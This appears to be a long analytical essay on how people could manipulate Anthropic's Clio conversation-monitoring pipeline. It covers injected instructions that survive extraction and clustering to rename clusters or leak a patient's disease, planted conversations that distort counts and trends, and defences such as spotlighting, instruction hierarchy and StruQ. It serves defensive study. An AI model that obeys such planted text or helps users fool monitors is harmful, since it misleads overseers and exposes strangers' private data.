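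But the outcomes for copies of the same text aren't independent. An extractor that drops the text from one conversation will probably drop it from the others, and the clustering algorithm puts nearly identical facets in the same place. If all 250 copies have the same outcome at both steps, the sample will almost certainly include some of them once they reach the cluster, but the overall chance is only 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 6%. The true value would lie between 6% and 28%.

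In a research run, an injection must also get past the aggregation threshold and the privacy auditor. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) covers much the same obstacles and concludes that the effort is far out of proportion to the reward, which it describes as changing "a handful of abstracted cluster labels".

### What survives the extractor

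Tamkin and colleagues assume conversations of 1,000 tokens and facets of 100 tokens in their cost estimate, so the extractor has to leave out most of the text and keep only what answers its question. A remark addressed to a cataloguing program isn't part of the user's overall request, so an extractor that works well would leave it out even without recognizing it as an attack.

Handovers between models lose information even when nobody interferes. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies chains of models that solve a problem together, where each model after the first reads only the previous one's output, and reports accuracy losses of up to 40 points. In some experiments the sending model is told to pass on the quantities and the question, and in others also the relationships between the quantities. The 40-point figure doesn't carry over to Clio, which describes conversations rather than solving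 problems, but Clio's summarizer, like the later models in these chains, cannot look up what the extractor left out. The experiments also test showing the later models the original problem as a remedy. In Clio, this would let the summarizer compare facets with transcripts, but it would also expose a second model to users' raw words.

The extractor filters too unreliably to count as a defence. Annamalai and colleagues checked what four small models kept in the facets of 100 invented medical conversations. Claude 3 Haiku kept the disease in 49% of them, the patient's gender in 53%, symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%. The smallest Qwen model tested kept symptoms in 92%. Clio's prompt tells the extractor to omit personal information, but the examples it gives are names, locations and contact details, so it is debatable whether mentioning an unnamed person's disease breaks the rule. The prompt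 also asks for no more than two sentences, but Tamkin and colleagues mention no program that truncates longer answers.

Distinctive wording has also survived in Anthropic's own system. After the 2026 pilot, privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases peculiar to that software. Nobody had planted the phrases, but according to Anthropic, this can happen when many unrelated people use the same tool, which gives its text the repetition an attacker would have to create by hand. In this case the models only reproduced wording, and getting them to do that is easier than getting them to follow an instruction. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they keep fewer distinctive phrases.

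### Landing in the right cluster

The clustering algorithm groups facets only by meaning, so an attacker who wants to rename a cluster of strangers' conversations needs facets similar to the ones from those conversations. The attacker's facets must also contain an instruction to the summarizer, which conflicts somewhat with this requirement because the instruction slightly changes their meaning.

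Getting planted text into a chosen cluster is harder when the operator divides the conversations into more clusters. With 20 clusters, a single one may hold everything medical, and any planted text about illness will end up there. With 2,000, childhood fevers and back pain may have separate clusters, so the planted text has to match a narrower topic.

Some attackers can avoid this problem. The network of accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords formed a large cluster of its own because its conversations were all alike. To hide, such a network would only need to get its cluster a harmless name. Its members could add the same text to every conversation, so nearly all of the conversations in the cluster would contain it.

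### The sample of 50 facets

If a share *p* of a cluster is planted, the chance that the summarizer reads at least one planted facet is

1 − (1 − p)^50

At 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, and at 5% it is about 92%. The table also shows the average number of planted facets in the sample and the chance that they make up more than half of it.

| Planted share of the cluster | Average number in the sample | At least one in the sample | More than half of the sample |
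|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 10 | over 99% | practically 0% |
| 40% | 20 | over 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% | 44% |
| 60% | 30 | over 99% | 90% |

The formula treats each of the 50 selections as a fresh draw from the whole cluster. This makes almost no difference for a cluster of 1,000, but in a small cluster the attacker's chances are better than the formula suggests. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that size the summarizer reads half of the facets, so a single planted facet has a 50% chance of being selected. If five are planted, there is a 97% chance that at least one is selected.

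Clio chooses the 50 comparison facets from other clusters only by how close they are to the cluster being named. A planted facet that narrowly misses the intended cluster could still appear in the summarizer's input, as an example of what the cluster does not contain. A false statement there would have little effect on the name, but an instruction might affect it, since the summarizer reads facets from inside and outside the cluster in one prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this.

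### Majorities and orders

False facets that contain no instructions influence a cluster's name through their share of the cluster. Clio prompts its summarizer for a name that is "reflective of most of the statements (rather than reflecting only one or two)". If 5% of a cluster is planted, the summarizer typically receives two or three false facets and 47 or 48 honest ones, and the name should stay the same. To outnumber the honest facets, an attacker needs to plant about half of the cluster.

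An order could in theory work from a single facet, so the third column of the table matters as well as the fourth. But the model is far from certain to obey an order in its sample. It would have to follow the order over the operator's own instructions, even though the other 49 facets are honest and give evidence that the requested name is wrong.

The prompt also requires the name to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours, which could help a minority. If Marta's cluster of shop notices is next to another cluster of shop notices, a few planted facets about gardening may be the clearest difference. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a label may overemphasize certain topics in a cluster, but they give no separate rate for this error.

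Cluster titles are usually accurate when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Anthropic's reviewers judged 99 of 100 titles from ordinary traffic accurate, and 96% of 83 titles from traffic that its safety tools had flagged. The inaccurate titles in the flagged group were usually too general about the type of harm. A violator would want a vague title, so a reviewer cannot tell from the title whether somebody caused the vagueness.

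The result also varies by chance. Anthropic ran the summarizer at a temperature of 1 and the extractor at 0.2, where temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. The same 50 facets can therefore receive different names in two runs, and an injected instruction that works once may fail the next time.

A summarizer that recognizes the planted text could describe it instead of obeying it, since "attempts to instruct a summarizing program" would accurately describe such a group. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a simpler test in which researchers had 13 models summarize web pages containing 100 different injections, then checked by hand whether each model followed the injected instruction and whether it pointed the injection out. The researchers caution that results from this single summarizing step can't stand for a complete system. A rate from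 such a test could at most inform the last factor in the formula above, and Clio's summarizer reads 50 short facets from different people, while these models read one page.

### A test on a copy of Clio

The main measurement of planted text passing through several models comes from Annamalai and colleagues, whose paper is due to appear at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their attacker wants to learn the disease of a patient whose illness a stranger has described to an AI assistant. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom. They plant conversations that resemble what they know of the stranger's, with text intended to make the summarizer mention the patient's medical history in the cluster's description. Then they look for the disease in the published descriptions.

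For each trial, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and added one invented medical conversation as the target and 49 planted conversations. Their copy of Clio dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, so the planted group would normally disappear from the results unless the target joined it. They repeated this for 100 targets and four model families, using a small model from each family as the extractor and a larger one as the summarizer (Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5 for Claude). They left the privacy auditor out of these trials and tested it separately.

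| Share of the 100 targets | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in the target's cluster | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Disease still present in the target's facet | 73% | 39% | 51% | 49% |
| Correct disease, by keyword search with guessing | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Correct disease, by a language model reading all descriptions | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Attacker gives an answer when guessing is not allowed | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |

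As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone and was right 22% of the time. The two rows of correct answers include guesses, because the attacker guessed when it found nothing useful in the descriptions. With Claude models, about half of the 34% came from guessing.

The last row is a better measure of what the planted text achieved. In that row, the attacker answered only when a description contained both the known details and a disease. These answers were always right for three of the families and 98.4% right for Qwen. The abstract's claim of success in "up to 65% of cases" matches the row's figure for Qwen. The row's figure for the Claude models, which are closest to what Anthropic uses, is 17%, but with only 100 targets the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 26%.

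The table also allows a rough estimate of where the attack failed. It could succeed only if the planted text shared the target's cluster and the target's facet still contained the disease. If these two conditions were independent, both would hold for 65% of targets with Qwen, 18% with Gemma, 27% with LLaMA and 21% with Claude. The attack gave an answer for 65%, 19%, 20% and 17%, respectively. If so, the summarizer revealed the disease in most cases where both conditions held, and the attack failed mainly at the earlier stages. But the conditions are probably related, since a facet full of medical detail is more likely to be clustered with planted text about symptoms. In the extreme case, both would hold for all 43% of the Claude targets that shared a cluster with the planted text, and the summarizer would have revealed the disease in only two fifths of them.

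A smaller experiment supports the first reading. Annamalai and colleagues replaced the medical targets with 100 requests to build an application, each containing a secret access key, and used the Claude models again. The attack recovered the key in 56 cases. In the other 44, the extractor had left the key out of the facet, so clustering and summarizing caused none of the failures. But the conditions favoured the attack, because the requests followed a template, asked for the key to appear unaltered, and named a company that the attacker already knew.

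The medical attack reached far fewer targets in larger runs. In these trials the attacker knew five symptoms, and the researchers added clusters as the number of conversations grew, keeping an average of 50 conversations per cluster. With Claude models, the attacker could answer for 26% of targets at 1,000 conversations, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. At the largest size, the planted text shared a cluster with 36% of targets for Qwen, 21% for LLaMA, 7% for Gemma and 5% for Claude. With about 2,000 clusters instead of about 20, resembling the target's general subject was no longer enough to put the planted text in the same cluster.

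Planting 1,000 conversations instead of 49 in the largest run made little difference to placement. The share rose from 5% to 9% with Claude models and fell by three percentage points with each of the other families, which could be chance with 100 targets. Planting more conversations also created a new problem for this attacker, because the summarizer reads only 50 facets and the target's own facet would be among them about 5% of the time.

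### From private facts to false descriptions

An attacker who wants a false description does not need a stranger's facet to appear in the sample, or the extractor to preserve anything from other people's conversations. Planting more conversations only makes the planted group more prominent. In these respects, a false description is an easier goal than the one Annamalai and colleagues tested.

Getting the summarizer to write something untrue is harder in another respect, because it has to depart from the facets it was given. In the basic attack, it had to add a true detail to a description of medical questions, which is close to what its operator wanted anyway.

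The researchers also tried a stealthy variant that comes closer to this. The planted text made the summarizer write a sentence about an unrelated academic task, so that the description would look harmless to anyone checking it. The description was deliberately false except for the name of the disease. The table shows how often the attacker could answer without guessing, with five known symptoms and 1,000 conversations.

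| Variant | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77% | 37% | 23% | 26% |
| Stealthy | 70% | 13% | 44% | 25% |

Every answer was correct in both variants. All descriptions of clusters that the target had joined contained an age, gender or symptom in the basic variant, compared with at most about 15% in the stealthy one. Annamalai and colleagues attribute the drop for Gemma to the more complicated text, which could go wrong in more ways as it passed through two models. For LLaMA, the more forceful wording that the stealthy variant needed worked better on both the extractor and the summarizer.

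The stealthy variant shows that planted text can pass through an extractor and a clustering step, then make a summarizer output a prewritten sentence. With Claude models, this worked for at least 25 of 100 targets. The true rate may be higher, because a trial counted as a success only if the target also joined the cluster and the sentence included the right disease.

But in a cluster at the minimum size, 49 of the 50 conversations were the attacker's, so almost nothing contradicted the planted text. The summarizer was supposed to find a name that fitted most of the facets, and most of them supported the same false sentence. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the attacker's share is 1% or 5%. At those shares, a planted facet is fairly likely to enter the sample, but 47 or more honest ones would contradict it. Any claim about renaming a large cluster of strangers' conversations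 would need a test under those conditions.

The experiment is more informative about a coordinated network that wants to disguise its own cluster, since such a network would supply nearly all the facets too. The network may not have to influence the summarizer, because if the extractor writes a harmless facet for every one of its conversations, a summarizer that is working correctly will produce a harmless description. Annamalai and colleagues give no separate figure for how often the extractor followed the planted instructions. It must have done so quite consistently, because a planted group of 49 could lose almost no members and still reach the minimum of 50.

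The setup limits how far the results apply to Anthropic's live system. The targets were synthetic, and the prompt that generated them required each to mention an age, a gender, symptoms and a medical history. Real users often leave some of these out. The attacker also knew which models the pipeline used and had separate wording for each model family. Annamalai and colleagues did not test whether wording prepared for one family works on another, which they list as future work.

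The background conversations may also matter. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and that some research questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Medical conversations might be more common in Claude's traffic, or form clusters of a different shape. Each study in the 2026 pilot drew on about 250,000 conversations, so the results at 100,000 are a better guide to a real run than those at 1,000, at least for an attacker who has to find a stranger's cluster.

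Anthropic describes its current prompts as "substantially the same" as those of 2024. But Haiku 3 dates from March 2024, and newer models may be much harder to manipulate with injected instructions. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested recent systems as judges, a plain order to ignore the question got no harmful request past any of them. However, their test involved a single decision about a single message, and the stealthy variant used far more elaborate text than a plain order.

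### How a wrong name passes up the hierarchy

After the summarizer names a cluster, no later model compares the name with the facets. Clio builds its hierarchy from cluster names and descriptions alone, so a wrong name can affect both the cluster's place in the hierarchy and its parent's name.

Suppose an attacker gets the cluster of shop notices, with its 1,000 conversations, renamed "Plan and maintain a vegetable garden". The new name puts the cluster among others about plants. Claude then assigns it to a parent about homes and gardens, and the 1,000 conversations count as gardening at every level above. An analyst who opens the category for small businesses won't find them. Nothing in the parent's name shows the error, because the false name fits there.

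A false name that fits under no parent has more effect on the parent it is placed under. Clio's base-level names should reflect most of the facets, but its parent names should reflect all of the clusters beneath them. If nine clusters concern customer notices and the tenth has a false name about gardening, a name that covers all ten has to be vaguer than one that covers only the nine. In the example with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 100 in the middle, a parent has ten clusters on average, so one false name is a tenth of what Claude reads when it names the parent.

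Higher-level clusters can also get vague names without an attack. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics, it placed a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". They call this valid but suboptimal. In their manual review, 97% of higher-level titles were accurate, but they judged each title by whether it matched the clusters below it, so a title based on false cluster names would also pass.

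Clio's instructions slightly favour categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a cluster wrongly labelled as harmful is more likely to influence the levels above it than one wrongly labelled as harmless. Anthropic warns researchers that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and attributes this partly to these instructions and partly to Claude's own behaviour. This bias helps an attacker who wants to make ordinary users look dangerous, while one who wants to conceal misuse has to overcome instructions, repeated at several stages, to name harmful topics specifically.

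Staff notice some misleading descriptions. During the pilot, Anthropic removed one facet from the results for the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters. The effect of a planted text would be much harder to spot, because it might change only one name among thousands, while a faulty question affects every cluster built on it.

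Cluster names could carry injected instructions, as well as errors, to higher levels of the hierarchy, because Claude reads the names in the same prompt as its own instructions. A name has at most ten words and a description two sentences, which leaves little room for an injection. Annamalai and colleagues left the hierarchy out of their copy of Clio because it mainly serves the user interface and analysts can see the base clusters anyway. Their results therefore don't measure how often an injected instruction or a false name would change the higher levels.

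## Distorting counts and trends

Analysts also use monitoring results to measure what share of conversations are on a topic and how fast it is growing. Clio's interface can colour clusters by size or growth rate, so an analyst may use these figures to choose which cluster to open. A user can distort the figures by injecting text that changes how the monitoring model labels a conversation. A user can also distort them without injection, by holding many ordinary conversations on the topic. The model labels each of these conversations correctly, but the total still gives a false picture of what other people do.

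### The price of a percentage point

Suppose that honest users hold N conversations in the period a study covers, and that a share p of them concerns some topic. An attacker who adds m conversations on that topic changes its share to

(pN + m) / (N + m)

Setting this equal to a target share q and solving for m gives

m = N (q − p) / (1 − q)

Raising a topic's share from 1% to 2% of conversations takes 0.01/0.98 × N added conversations on that topic, or about 0.0102N, where N is the number of honest conversations. In a hypothetical month with 100 million honest conversations, an attacker would have to add about 1.02 million. That would take about 3,400 accounts, each holding ten conversations a day for thirty days.

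Injection barely reduces the number of conversations an attacker needs here. An attacker who relabels conversations that would have taken place anyway needs (q − p)N of them, or 1 million, compared with 1.02 million without injection. Some of the injections will also fail, so anyone who only wants a topic to look more common does better to have ordinary conversations about it.

Random sampling doesn't reduce the planted share. If the operator draws 250,000 conversations from the invented month, the sample will contain about 2,475 honest and 2,525 planted conversations on the topic, so the topic will still make up 2% of the total. Chance moves a share of this size by only about 0.02 percentage points in such a sample. But because the attacker can't choose which conversations the operator draws, they have to plant in proportion to all the traffic, which means about 400 planted conversations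 for each one that ends up in the sample.

The sampling method affects how many conversations an attacker has to supply. When Anthropic samples replies instead of conversations, a conversation with twenty replies is about twenty times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one, so a few long conversations count for as much as many short ones.

Raising a topic's share by one percentage point also takes more planted conversations when the topic is already common. According to Anthropic, a Stanford laboratory found in the 2026 pilot that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations. Moving a share from 50% to 51% takes planted conversations equal to about 2.04% of the existing total, twice as many as moving it from 1% to 2%.

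Making a topic look smaller takes far more planted conversations than making it look bigger. The attacker has to dilute the topic with conversations about other things, and lowering its share from p to q takes N(p/q − 1) of them. Halving a topic from 2% to 1% takes N planted conversations, as many as all the honest users hold together. Injection makes more sense for this purpose, at least for an attacker who produces much of the topic. A network that holds half of the conversations on a 2% topic could lower the measured share to 1% by getting its own million conversations relabelled.

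### Rare topics, small groups and averages

Smaller topics take proportionally less effort to distort. The table shows what it takes to double a topic's share in the invented month, and how many conversations on the topic then appear in a sample of 250,000.

| Honest share | Planted conversations needed | In the sample before | In the sample after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,020,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
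| 0.1% | 100,200 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 25 | 50 |

At ten conversations a day, 34 accounts could produce the 10,000 conversations in the last row within the month. If the operator drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the minimum that Annamalai and colleagues used in their copy of Clio, the topic would be missing from the results without the planted conversations. With them, it would have roughly an even chance of appearing, provided the clustering algorithm gave it its own cluster. An attacker may therefore change whether readers learn of a rare topic at all.

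Breakdowns within a cluster are easy to distort for the same reason. Tamkin and colleagues compared each language's share of a cluster with its share of the whole sample, and reported the topics on which Spanish, Chinese or Japanese conversations were unusually frequent. In a cluster of 200 conversations with 10 in Japanese, 11 planted ones would double the Japanese share from 5% to about 10%. At the sampling rate above, the attacker would have to hold about 4,400 conversations for 11 to be sampled.

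A screener has a similar effect because it shrinks the total against which the analyst measures everything else. If one conversation in a hundred concerns politics and the analyst studies only those, raising a theme from 1% to 2% of them takes about 10,200 conversations instead of 1.02 million.

Trends are easy to distort because an attacker needs to change only one of the two numbers being compared. A topic that stays at 0.1% of honest traffic will seem to grow by half if someone plants about 50,000 conversations on it in the second month. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and another partner in the pilot, compared use of Anthropic's coding tool before and after a model release. An attacker who planted conversations only after such a release would make the resulting change look like an effect of the new model.

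Someone could also fake a decline by planting prompts early and then stopping. Anthropic can cause a decline by banning accounts. When it removed the network that had asked for search-engine keywords, conversations on that topic must have become rarer, even though no honest user had lost interest.

In all these cases, each planted conversation adds at most one to a count. Injection is much more useful against an average of open-ended numbers, because a single conversation can shift it by any amount. METR's study relies on Claude's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI. Suppose the true mean over 250,000 conversations is one hour, and injected text gets the extractor to record 1,000 hours for 250 of them. The mean roughly doubles, although the attacker has altered only one conversation in a thousand. The median would hardly change. METR hasn't finished its analysis.

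Injection also has an advantage when the statistic measures the assistant's conduct. A user who wants Claude to look careless can't simply make it answer carelessly, but might get the extractor to report that it did. The user's mood, which the University of Oxford studied in the pilot, is easier to fake without injection because a user can just act annoyed.

### Errors without an attacker

Cluster results contain a good deal of error even when nobody interferes. In August 2026 Anthropic published guidance advising researchers not to treat clusters as precise measurements of how often something happens.

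One cause of distorted counts is asking Claude for a judgement about every conversation. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about the user's attitude to running, and might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting down. The distortion is greatest when Claude is asked to identify a problem, because it will find one in an ordinary conversation and state it plainly, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

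Claude's tendency to interpret conversations uncharitably adds to this. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". The summarizer then writes a cluster's description from many such judgements and can make them harsher, so the label sounds worse than a typical conversation in the cluster.

The 2024 finding that about 3% of conversations don't clearly fit their cluster comes from reviewers' checks of 5,904 assignments. It applies only to clusters based on a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns that nobody validated questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions in that work, and an injected false report would be hardest to contradict on those questions.

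The sizes of clusters are uncertain too. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, and the algorithm may then split one topic across several clusters or combine several small topics in one. Anthropic merges some clusters that would be too small to release. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If Marta asked for her closure notice and then for a bread recipe, only one of the two requests would be counted. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters for detail.

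The best overall measure of Clio's accuracy comes from a test on artificial conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio grouped the conversations without being given the subjects, and Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects. The researchers believe this was partly because Claude had been evasive when it wrote them.

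If errors spread evenly over the other 19 subjects, a 6% error rate makes rare subjects look more common than they are. A subject with 5% of the conversations, the average in this test, loses 0.3 percentage points to other subjects and gains 0.3 from them, so its measured size is correct. A subject with 1% loses only 0.06 points and gains 0.31, so its measured size is 1.25%, a quarter too high. An attacker would have to plant about 253,000 conversations in the invented month to produce the same excess.

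An analyst who finds a rare topic at 1.25% therefore has no reason to suspect planting. If the next run gives a different figure, the change may come from the wording of the facets or the random start of the clustering algorithm. An analyst who can't open the conversations has little way to tell these causes apart.

The noise hides some kinds of tampering better than others. An error that stays the same from month to month cancels out of a trend, so a sudden rise under an unchanged method still stands out. Repeated runs on the same sample would show which differences come from the clustering, but they would not reveal planted conversations, which are in the sample every time. A more accurate model would not help either, because it would count those conversations more reliably. Finding them requires checking who held the conversations, which Anthropic can do in a safety run, as it did with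 the keyword network.

### Anthropic's case that planting is impractical

Anthropic considered whether someone might plant conversations to make a topic look larger or to create a cluster. It classes this as a research integrity concern, not as one of the harms its privacy rules are meant to prevent. It thinks planting is impractical and, for the reasons, refers to a passage about a different attacker, who hopes to push a particular person's conversations into a cluster small enough to reveal something about them.

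According to that passage, Anthropic discloses the period it samples conversations from only after a study, so an attacker must plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers are asking. The planted conversations must then be selected in random sampling, form a group large enough to keep, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic therefore considers the attack possible but not worth the effort.

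Several of these obstacles are much lower for someone who only wants to change a count.

| Obstacle | For changing a count | For learning about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown window | Steady planting covers every window, at a higher total cost | The person's conversation must fall in the window too |
| Unknown question | Matters little if the study sorts conversations by topic | The question must lead the extractor to record the private fact |
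| Random sampling | Leaves the planted share unchanged | Will probably leave out the person's conversation |
| Minimum cluster size | No obstacle for a topic that is already common | The attacker must supply most of the cluster |
| Review | Ordinary conversations contain nothing to object to | The private fact must get past the reviewers |

In both cases, not knowing the window makes the attack harder. Someone who wants to affect a study at an unknown time within a year has to keep planting for all twelve months, which takes twelve times the resources of one month and gives Anthropic more time to notice the accounts.

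The two aims differ most clearly under random sampling. When 250,000 conversations are drawn from about 100 million, each has a 0.25% chance of being selected, and planting other conversations doesn't raise that chance. Annamalai and colleagues always included the target's conversation in the data, and their largest run with Claude models had a 2% success rate. If that rate applied here, the overall chance of success would be 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Regular users are more exposed, since a person who had discussed the illness in twenty separate conversations would have about a 5% chance of having at least one in the sample. Anthropic's argument is still strong for attacks on a chosen person.

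Human review does little to prevent false counts. In the pilot, staff checked every cluster description for privacy or safety threats and quality problems, and they redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study. They would have no reason to redact or remove a cluster of genuine requests for vegetarian recipes, even if one organization had written half of the requests.

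### The reply, and the evidence behind it

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the pilot changed who might attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, can learn how a study works before it takes place, and they stand to gain from the published results. Anthropic's analysis covers an outsider who plants conversations blindly and, separately, a malicious researcher who can only design a bad question. It doesn't cover someone who has a researcher's knowledge and also plants conversations.

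The pilot's timetable makes this objection somewhat plausible. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the samples came from April and May. Each group wrote its own questions, so a participant who knew roughly when the samples would be taken could have planted conversations to suit those questions. Anthropic tests every study on WildChat before it uses Claude conversations, but that test would not reveal the plan because WildChat contains none of the planted material.

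Advance knowledge helps an attacker most in distorting a count. The attacker then knows the question and perhaps the window, and not knowing these was the main remaining difficulty. The same knowledge helps in an attack on one person, but that person's conversation still has to be in the sample. Researchers are also more likely to have a motive for distorting a count, because they may badly want a particular result, while few would have a reason to look for a particular stranger's illness. Anthropic hopes to admit more research groups, which would increase the number of people with advance knowledge.

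Annamalai and colleagues also argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and that malicious actors reportedly do this routinely. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted. The relevant part is about companies that trained models on another model's answers without permission. Training a model this way is called distillation.

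The largest campaign came from operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Smaller campaigns were linked to Moonshot, with over 23 million exchanges in the same months, and DeepSeek, with 12.1 million in two weeks. The 1.02 million planted conversations in the invented month come to 34,000 a day, a little over 1% of the largest campaign's peak.

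These figures show that an organization can run thousands of false accounts and send millions of requests. They are weaker evidence about planting in a study of consumer use. The report counts exchanges, and one conversation may contain dozens of them. It also doesn't separate consumer accounts from the programming interface for developers. It mentions stolen developer keys, which suggests that much of the traffic came through that interface, whereas the pilot drew only on consumer plans. "Routinely" also overstates the source, since Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones.

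Older evidence fits the consumer case better. The automated keyword network that Tamkin and colleagues described used the free version of Claude.ai and was large enough to form a cluster. This confirms that automated accounts can reach the traffic Clio studies, but Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number of conversations, so it's unclear how far such accounts could shift a percentage.

Anthropic caught the campaigns described in its September report, and its staff look for irregular account activity and can demand proof of identity. But it had counted 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign alone, and when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another. They also had a commercial reason to tolerate losing accounts. Someone who wants to change a percentage in a research paper would usually have less to gain and would give up sooner.

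The evidence of mass use has little bearing on the attack that Annamalai and colleagues have in mind, because that attack needs the target's conversation to be in the sample, and more volume can't put it there. At a sampling rate of one in 400, an attacker has to hold about 19,600 conversations to get 49 planted ones into the sample, far fewer than any of these campaigns involved. Producing a false count takes little besides volume, and documented campaigns have exceeded the volume needed many times over, though perhaps not through consumer accounts.

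The easiest aim is to make a rare topic appear in a study, which takes a smaller campaign. Someone who knew about the study in advance could do it with the 10,000 conversations and 34 accounts from the earlier example. Anthropic lists this as a possible aim, but most of the obstacles it describes would hardly affect such an attempt.

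## Making the monitoring model harder to instruct

If a monitoring model ignored every instruction in the text it reads, users could no longer dictate its verdicts, facets or cluster names, though it would still count planted conversations. Operators can work towards such a model by changing the prompt's layout, marking the user's text, training the model, and adding separate detectors. These methods often do well against injections that researchers wrote in advance, but much worse against an attacker who can see the result and try again.

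### The layout of Clio's prompts

Before the extractor reads a conversation, a program converts it to an XML-based format, in which tags mark where each part begins and ends. Tamkin and colleagues say this improves performance. The tags could also help against injection, because a line that imitates the operator's question is less convincing when the model can see that it's inside the transcript. This protection weakens if a user can type the closing tag, since the rest of the message then seems to come from outside the transcript. In describing the format, Tamkin and colleagues don't mention whether the program removes tags that users type.

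The extractor's question comes after the transcript, and the prompt states it twice. The only text before the transcript is a line introducing the conversation, so an injected order to disregard earlier instructions has almost nothing to cancel. A user who knows the layout can instead inject text that refers to the question that follows. The summarizer's prompt starts with its main instructions, followed by the 100 facets inside tags and then a short reminder.

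Anthropic also supplies the start of the extractor's answer, which for the main facet ends with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". If a user orders the extractor to print an unrelated sentence, that sentence would fit badly after these words, but if the user orders it to report a different request, that request would fit well. The supplied words also call the answer "privacy-preserving", which suggests that Anthropic wrote them with personal information in mind.

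The published prompt may work against the operator by giving the model both the transcript and the question as user messages. Many developers train models to give an operator's messages more authority than a user's, but that training can't help when both texts are labeled as coming from a user.

Tamkin and colleagues report no injection test, so the best evidence comes from similar layouts elsewhere. Prompt sandwiching repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested it in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a model reads emails, messages and calendar entries that may contain injected instructions. The repetition lowered the success rate of a fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 21%. When the attacker could revise the text after each attempt, the rate was 100% without the repetition and 95%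 with it. Putting the question last takes almost no effort, so an operator may as well do it, but shouldn't expect much protection from it.

### Marking the user's text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes ways to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. In the simplest, the operator puts a symbol before and after the text and tells the model never to obey anything in between. In another, called datamarking, a program inserts a token throughout the text, for example in place of every space, and the operator explains the token in the prompt. Marta's closure notice would then have the token between words, and so would any line she addressed to a cataloguing program, even if she had typed a closing tag in front of it.

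Google tried a version of this on Gemini, inserting a token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this made Gemini less likely to follow injected instructions and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. But it worked mainly because the extra tokens broke up the wording of the injected instructions, so the researchers expect it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. This is a drawback for Clio, which reads conversations in many languages.

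A marker every eight characters also makes a transcript at least 50% longer in tokens, if a token covers about four characters of English. On the 2024 estimate, that would add about $20 to the extractor's cost of $45 for 100,000 conversations. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict, because Anthropic's reviewers checked only summaries of unmarked text.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

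Under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, a model learns to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The operator's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then by material such as web pages and tool output. To use this for monitoring, an operator would put its question in the system message and give the transcript the lowest rank, which is not how Clio's published prompts arrange them.

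A model trained this way may also ignore harmless instructions from lower ranks. This is a nuisance in an assistant, but a monitoring model should ignore all such instructions anyway. It is less clear how well the hierarchy resists a determined attacker. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested related methods in *May I have your Attention?* but left this one out because OpenAI has not released its implementation.

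StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, tries to give instructions and data separate channels. It reserves special tokens to mark where the data begins and ends, and a filter removes those tokens from any outside text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then train a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Some training examples contain only a legitimate instruction, which the model learns to follow, while others also contain an instruction inside the data, which it learns to ignore. As with other markers, the separation depends on how well the model has been trained to respect it.

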